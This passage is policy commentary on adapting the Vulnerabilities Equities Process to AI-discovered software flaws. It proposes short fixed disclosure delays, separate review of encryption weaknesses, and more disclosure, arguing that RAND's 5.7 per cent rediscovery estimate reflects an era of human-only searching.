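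The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) could be adapted for AI if companies remained free to report ordinary software flaws directly to the software's developers. The government could ask companies to delay a report in exceptional cases, but only for a short period fixed in advance, and an agency that doesn't break codes should run the review. Weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption need separate treatment, since there may be no single developer to notify and replacing an encryption method can take years. For these, the review board would have to decide how much to tell the public at each stage, and an outside panel with access to the evidence could check that the board was not delaying disclosure to help intelligence collection.

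Even without new rules, the board should be reporting a larger share of flaws than it did in 2017. One of its criteria is the likelihood that somebody else will find the flaw. RAND estimated that likelihood at 5.7 per cent a year, which made it fairly easy to justify keeping a flaw secret, but the estimate describes a period when people did nearly all the searching.
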